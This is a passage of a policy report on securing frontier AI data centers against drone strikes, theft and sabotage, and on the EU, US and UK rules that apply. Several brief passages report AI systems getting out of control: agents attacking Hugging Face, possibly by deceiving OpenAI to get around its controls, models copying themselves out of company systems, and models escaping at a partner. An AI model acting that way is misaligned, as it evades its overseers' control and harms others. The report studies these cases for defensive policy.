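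The Yandex strikes probably affected AI work. The three sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, according to Mint's *Decoded*, and sanctions make such chips hard for Russia to replace. It is unclear how many of the chips survived. *드론 한대에 도시 멈췄다…전쟁 표적 된 데이터센터* (윤, 2026) reports that the Vladimir strike alone destroyed thousands of servers, but a researcher quoted by Politico said nobody really knew the extent of the damage.

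A data center's customers can affect whether it becomes a target. Kubo Macak, an expert on the law of war, told Politico that a site counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it would bring a concrete military advantage. A site that stores secret military data or runs military AI tools might meet the first condition. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work. AWS declined to comment on the claim. An AI company that rents space in a shared building may therefore be at risk because of other tenants' military contracts.

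### Fences, guards and drone defenses

Data centers have fences, cameras, alarms and guards to keep out intruders, but they were not designed to withstand missiles (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026).

These measures work together against an intruder. An alarm alerts the guards, and barriers delay the intruder until they arrive. If guards need five minutes to respond, a fence that takes 30 seconds to cut and a door that takes four minutes to force are not quite enough, even if the alarm sounds at the fence. A stronger door or a sensor farther out would help.

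Distance protects against a vehicle bomb. The distance needed to keep the blast pressure at a given level grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight:

distance = k × weight^(1/3)

If 30 meters is enough distance for a 100-kilogram bomb, an 800-kilogram bomb needs 60 meters. Posts and ditches that keep trucks away are therefore a cheap way to protect the building, as well as substations and fuel tanks near the fence.

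Drones can fly over barriers on the ground. Peter Judge of Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that operators can put protective screens around generators and ventilation units, and hang nets or screens to obstruct surveillance from the air. Radar, cameras and radio sensors can detect an approaching drone. Stopping it is harder, because aviation law generally forbids private companies to jam or shoot down drones without official permission. Jamming also fails against newer drones that don't use a radio link. A warning can still give people time to take cover, but the state has to provide any real air defense.

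The UAE is considering underground halls, blast-resistant buildings and more widely spread sites, according to Arab48's *أمازون ويب سيرفيسز" تفشل في استعادة منشآتها السحابية المتضررة في البحرين* (2026). Burying the computers leaves the cooling equipment exposed, because it has to release their heat outside. Using several sites works well for a service that answers users' questions, because each site can run its own copy of the model. It works less well for training, because the slow connections proposed in the SL5 draft push a company toward one large site for each training run, and a single large site is the easiest target for a drone.

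### Spare capacity and distant copies

AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other. A signal in optical fiber makes the round trip in about a millisecond, so two zones can both confirm each change before a customer notices any delay. But zones this close can all be within range of the same drones or depend on the same power grid.

AI training doesn't need such close copies, because a company can send each checkpoint to another continent while training continues. In a disaster, it would lose only the progress made since the last complete copy. A 10-terabyte checkpoint takes about 2.2 hours to send at 10 gigabits per second.

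The machines are much harder to duplicate than the data. MiroHost could reserve enough ordinary servers abroad, but no company is likely to keep a second gigawatt of AI chips idle as a backup. After a strike, an AI developer would probably have to move its public service to its remaining sites and postpone training. It should decide in advance which customers to serve first, particularly if hospitals or emergency services depend on its models.

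### How many copies of the weights should a company keep?

Every extra copy protects against loss but gives thieves another target. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of theft in a given year, and that these events are independent. (Both figures are invented.) With n copies:

chance of losing every copy = 0.05ⁿ

chance that someone steals at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

| Copies | Chance of losing them all | Chance of a theft |
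|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% |

The second copy brings most of the benefit, and by the fifth the company is adding risk for almost no extra benefit. The copies have to be far apart, because two copies in Bahrain, for example, could have been lost together.

Encryption lets a company keep a backup of its model weights in a distant vault with less risk of theft. If the key is stored somewhere else, a thief who takes the drive gets nothing useful. Losing the key would then be as bad as losing the weights, so the company can split it mathematically into three parts, any two of which are enough to restore it. The company can still recover the key if a fire destroys one part, and a corrupt employee who holds one part cannot decrypt the backup alone.

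Backups also have to survive sabotage. If a system automatically copies every change to the second site, it will copy a poisoned dataset or a deletion within seconds. At least one backup should therefore be offline or impossible to overwrite. The company should also keep several older versions, because it may take months to discover that someone has altered a model. Those older versions need the same protection against theft for as long as the model is worth stealing.

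### Locked doors and fast exits

American building codes generally give escape priority over security, so anyone inside must be able to open an exit door without a key. Some buildings may use locks that hold an exit shut for 15 seconds after someone pushes the door, but these must release at once if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails.

An insider could set off the alarm and walk out with a drive in the confusion. To guard against this, the site can lead its emergency exits into a fenced yard, at a safe distance from the building, where guards check people once they are out of danger. Locking people inside instead would be unacceptable, especially in a building with large batteries and extinguishing gas. Workstations can lock automatically when the alarm sounds, and cameras can record who leaves by which door.

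The mantrap of a high-security room needs the same care, because it could trap someone between its two doors. Firefighters also have to get in quickly. A company can vet and train the local crews and agree that they may enter without an escort in an emergency. After such an entry, it should treat the room as compromised until staff have searched it for devices and checked the equipment.

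## Which laws and standards apply, and who checks?

A company can skip most of the protections described so far if nobody requires them. Laws, standards and company promises are meant to prevent this. A law binds everyone it covers, and a government can punish those who break it. A standard is a technical specification that a company may ignore unless a law or contract requires it. A company promise, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, binds only the company that made it, and that company can usually change it.

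The table compares the main rules on the security of frontier AI. (Workplace safety law is separate and protects the people on the site.)

| Rule | Who is covered | What must be secured | What must be reported | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model and its physical infrastructure | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
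| California SB 53 (law) | Frontier developers; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in revenue | Unreleased weights, as the company's own published framework describes | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (law, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | As in California, mainly what the company publishes | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
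| NIST draft SP 800-239 (standard) | Anyone who adopts it | The computing environment | Nothing | Nobody | None, unless a contract requires it |
| White House accord (promise) | Six companies | Internal controls | No public duty | An outside auditor and a board committee | None |

### The European Union's security duty

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to protect both the models and the infrastructure that holds them. Such models are the most capable ones, and their misuse or failure could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who led the drafting of the detailed rules had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that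 hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

The Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains what that means. Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while other companies have to do so in some other way. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

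Each signatory must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover both insiders and outside attackers. The code's definition of an outside attacker closely follows RAND's OC3: about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A company that fully met the goal would therefore be close to SL3, although the code does not name a RAND level for it. The code mentions RAND's report on model weights only once, as an example of guidance against which a company can compare its measures.

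The code doesn't specify how much access those insiders have. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes the ones with the most access, so the company may have to explain to the AI Office which insiders it intends to stop.

The code's security measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores weights
- 256-bit encryption of stored and transmitted weights
- background checks on people who can read or change unreleased weights
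- sandboxes that keep models from copying themselves out
- restricted entry to data centers, with regular searches for unauthorized people and devices

A company may replace any of these with a measure that achieves the same aim, and it may phase them in as its models become more capable.

The security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models were only about three months behind the best closed ones, so the commitment may not apply to a given model for long.

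Outside checks are also limited. The code calls for independent security reviews if a company's own expertise is inadequate, but few companies will want to admit that. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model's security, but only when they put the model on the market. A model that stays inside the company, like the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, may never need such a report.

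### The Commission's first requests

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to August 24. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, but the press had reported them by then.)

Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their cybersecurity and the physical protection of their infrastructure. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the main question was how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq also links the 30 companies to copyright, but Arab48 links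 them to security. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, though cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic.

If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. The Commission can also test a model itself or order specific changes. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission seeks experts on "embedded" evaluations, presumably by evaluators who work inside a company.

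The Commission was still reviewing the replies in October. A request does not in itself mean that a company has broken the law, and no company appears to have been fined for weak security by early December. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, the point at which 3% exceeds €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Staffing may limit enforcement more than the size of the fines does. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The steps reported so far do not include routine inspections of data centers.

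### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from tampering or transfer by insiders and outsiders. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text.

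The law therefore makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. This makes it easy to comply by promising very little, and exposes companies that promise more to penalties if they fall short. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law does not require a security audit.

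The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not worry a large developer much, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 26 minutes. The publicity from a lawsuit might hurt the company more than the fine.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, argues that a federal law should let agencies set minimum safety measures and enforce them. The argument for California's approach is that companies can change their defenses faster than legislators can amend a list of required measures. ARI's proposal would keep some of that flexibility, because agencies can also update standards faster than legislatures can.

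ARI cited New York's RAISE Act as a stronger model because the bill the legislature passed in 2025 required cybersecurity protections and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's. It has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its own oversight office. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, so a company that operates nationwide may have to follow several versions of these rules.

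### What must a company report after a theft?

Suppose a developer discovers on March 1 that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt.

Under the EU code, the company has five days, until March 6, to send the AI Office a first report describing the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. It then sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day limit also applies if the model copied itself out of the company's systems. If the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the limit would be two days.

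In California, a company might not have to report the theft of model weights. SB 53 counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". By the time anyone could connect an injury to the stolen model, the thief might have had it for months. The law's 24-hour reporting deadline applies only to incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

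The attack on Hugging Face would also be hard to classify in California. It injured nobody, so it would qualify mainly if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The European code lists cyberattacks, and Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes to close this gap by requiring US developers to report any theft of a covered model's weights within 15 days, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would also have to run regular practice attacks on weights, research secrets, training infrastructure and defenses against insiders. They would tell a government agency what kinds of weakness they found and how far they had fixed them. Outside testers with access to models whose safeguards are reduced would need matching security. This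 requirement would have helped at the partner where Anthropic's own models got out.

The think tank IAPS instead recommends that the federal rule on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure cover AI data centers, and that companies and governments share information about near misses. IAPS argues that the government could in turn give companies declassified intelligence about attackers, which would give them a reason to report besides avoiding a fine.

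### The White House accord

The US federal government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments for frontier AI security. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to police themselves, according to the Associated Press. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

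An outside auditor could still be useful if allowed to examine the systems that hold the weights and to publish unfavorable findings, but would add little if limited to reading written policies and reporting to the company.

### What critical infrastructure status changes

In September 2024 the United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The designation gave operators closer contact with the security services and provided a government team to coordinate the response to a serious attack or outage. It did not in itself impose security duties on operators or give inspectors a right to enter.

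Those powers have to come from legislation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as the government introduced it in November 2025, would extend the UK's existing security regulations to data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if they serve only their owner. Operators would have to manage risks to their systems, give initial notice of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would oversee them. Fines for the most serious breaches could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

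These rules suit the attacks on availability described in the last section, because they are mainly meant to keep essential services running. They are less suited to theft, since a thief can copy a model without interrupting any service. They also put most of the responsibility on the data center's operator, who may have no access to a tenant's weights.

The UK also has a voluntary code on AI cybersecurity. When it announced the code, the UK government said it would also place binding requirements on the few companies developing the most powerful AI systems. No such law appears to be in force yet.

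### Why ordinary data center standards fall short

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares widely used security standards with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It covers NIST's general catalogs, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common type of audit for cloud companies. It concludes that these standards work well for their intended systems but were not written for AI training.

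The clearest mismatch concerns network traffic. Ordinary standards assume that most dangerous traffic crosses the edge of the network, where a firewall can inspect it. In a training cluster, most data moves between the accelerators inside. If 100,000 accelerators each have a 400-gigabit connection, they can together send:

100,000 × 400 = 40 million gigabits per second

Inspecting all the traffic inside the cluster would take 400,000 firewalls that each handle 100 gigabits per second. The cluster therefore lacks the internal inspection points that the standards call for, and an attacker who gets in can move around with less chance of detection.

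The standards also don't cover checkpoints adequately. They have no common terms for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a training run, so two companies might record the same incident differently. Outside classified facilities, they contain little about stray radio signals from equipment.

Responding to a computer break-in is difficult too, because isolating a suspicious machine, which is routine in an office network, may stop an expensive job in a training cluster. Security staff then face the same pressure to keep the site running as the electricians who work on its power supply.

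The Foundation recommends starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding requirements for AI, as the SL5 draft does. In the meantime, companies should protect checkpoint storage and the management network as strictly as their most sensitive systems. The analysis covers only sites with a single owner and user, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power.

### NIST, CAISI and ETSI

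NIST is developing standards for secure AI data centers with its center for AI standards (CAISI) and a Defense Department supercomputing program. The first product, draft SP 800-239, covers only the computing environment. NIST accepted comments on it until September 25, 2026. NIST's July 2026 workshop also covered construction, operational technology and staff vetting, which the draft leaves for later.

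A voluntary NIST document can become binding through contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the government already requires contractors to follow SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security controls, and says the new guidance may enter contracts the same way. This would give the government considerable influence over companies that sell to it, but none over developers that don't. The draft guidance would need more measurable requirements before it could be used in contracts.

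TS 104 033, a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, deals with the security of AI computing platforms, meaning the hardware and basic software on which models run. It can help a buyer compare platforms, but it doesn't cover the guards, the building or the staff. Another ETSI document, TS 104 223, is based on the UK's voluntary code and sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in general.

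The available standards therefore cover different parts of a site, and none covers all of it. IAPS recommends writing a single standard in phases, starting with today's best practice and later adding protection against attacks by states. Governments could then cite the standard in contracts and export rules, and insurers could use it to set premiums. It would also give companies a credible way to prove that they had invested in security.

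### How do these checks compare with laboratory inspections?

| | US laboratory with select agents | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Must register with the government | No permission needed; the EU requires notice of a systemic-risk model |
| Vetting of staff | The government clears each person with access | The company vets its own staff |
| Visits | Federal inspectors made 196 inspections in 2024 | No routine government inspection of security |
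| Theft | Must report any theft or loss | Five days under the EU code; in California, only if someone is hurt |
| Sanctions | Fines, prison or loss of registration | Fines; the EU can also withdraw a model |

The laboratory rules are stricter in almost every row. The EU rules come closest, because they let officials demand information, test a model and remove it from the market. But those officials depend heavily on what a company writes about its own security.

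Copying the laboratory system would not be enough, though. An inspector can find a missing vial by comparing a freezer's contents with the laboratory's records, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. An inspector of an AI site would have to examine access logs, search for unregistered copies and stage practice thefts. People with the skills to do this could earn far more at the companies they inspect, so the EU's drafting experts advised paying much more than the usual government salary.

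### Should AI facilities need a license?

Under a licensing system, a company would need government approval before it trained or stored certain models at a site, and the government could withdraw it if the site failed an inspection. No country appears to have such a system for the security of frontier AI.

One argument for licensing is that a company bears only part of the losses from a theft, so it has reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Nevo makes this argument for a national program. A license could also require shielded rooms and separate control networks before construction starts, and IAPS points out that these are much cheaper to include in a new building than to add later. Inspectors may also find problems that companies miss, as Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its incidents.

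Opponents of inspection worry that it would expose secrets. To check a site, inspectors have to learn where the weights are and how the defenses work, and a government office that held this information for every leading developer would be an obvious target for spies. A government can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive records at the site and giving security clearance to only a few inspectors. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Refusing all inspection also carries risks, as the fire in Daejeon showed.

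Cost matters most to smaller developers. As an illustration, suppose a license costs $20 million a year in staff, equipment and paperwork. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 20% for one that brings in $100 million. Large developers might welcome a rule that kept competitors out.

A threshold can protect small companies. Anthropic's proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cover Anthropic itself. The drawback is that it would miss a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this problem in SB 53 and left it for a later law.

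Licensing also lets officials decide which companies may operate, and they could use that power to favor some and punish others. Under Anthropic's proposal for blocking unsafe models, an agency could act only on listed violations and might have to persuade a court first, with a faster procedure for urgent dangers. Similar limits on facility licensing would make abuse harder, but they would also slow the response to a site that was leaking.

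The most practical objection is that inspectors have no complete standard to apply. A site could get a license based on SOC 2 or a similar audit even if nobody can monitor its training network. That is a good reason to delay a pass-or-fail license, but it does not rule out registering and inspecting the most important sites now. Inspectors would learn which requirements work, and the people writing the standards need that information.

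It is also unclear who should hold the license when one company owns the building, another runs the computers and a third owns the model. If only the building's owner holds it, the developer could move its weights to an unlicensed site. If only the developer holds it, inspectors may have no right to examine the cooling controls. A license would probably have to cover a particular activity at a particular site and bind every company involved. Companies could still move the work abroad, though IAPS suggests governments could make security a condition for exporting AI chips.
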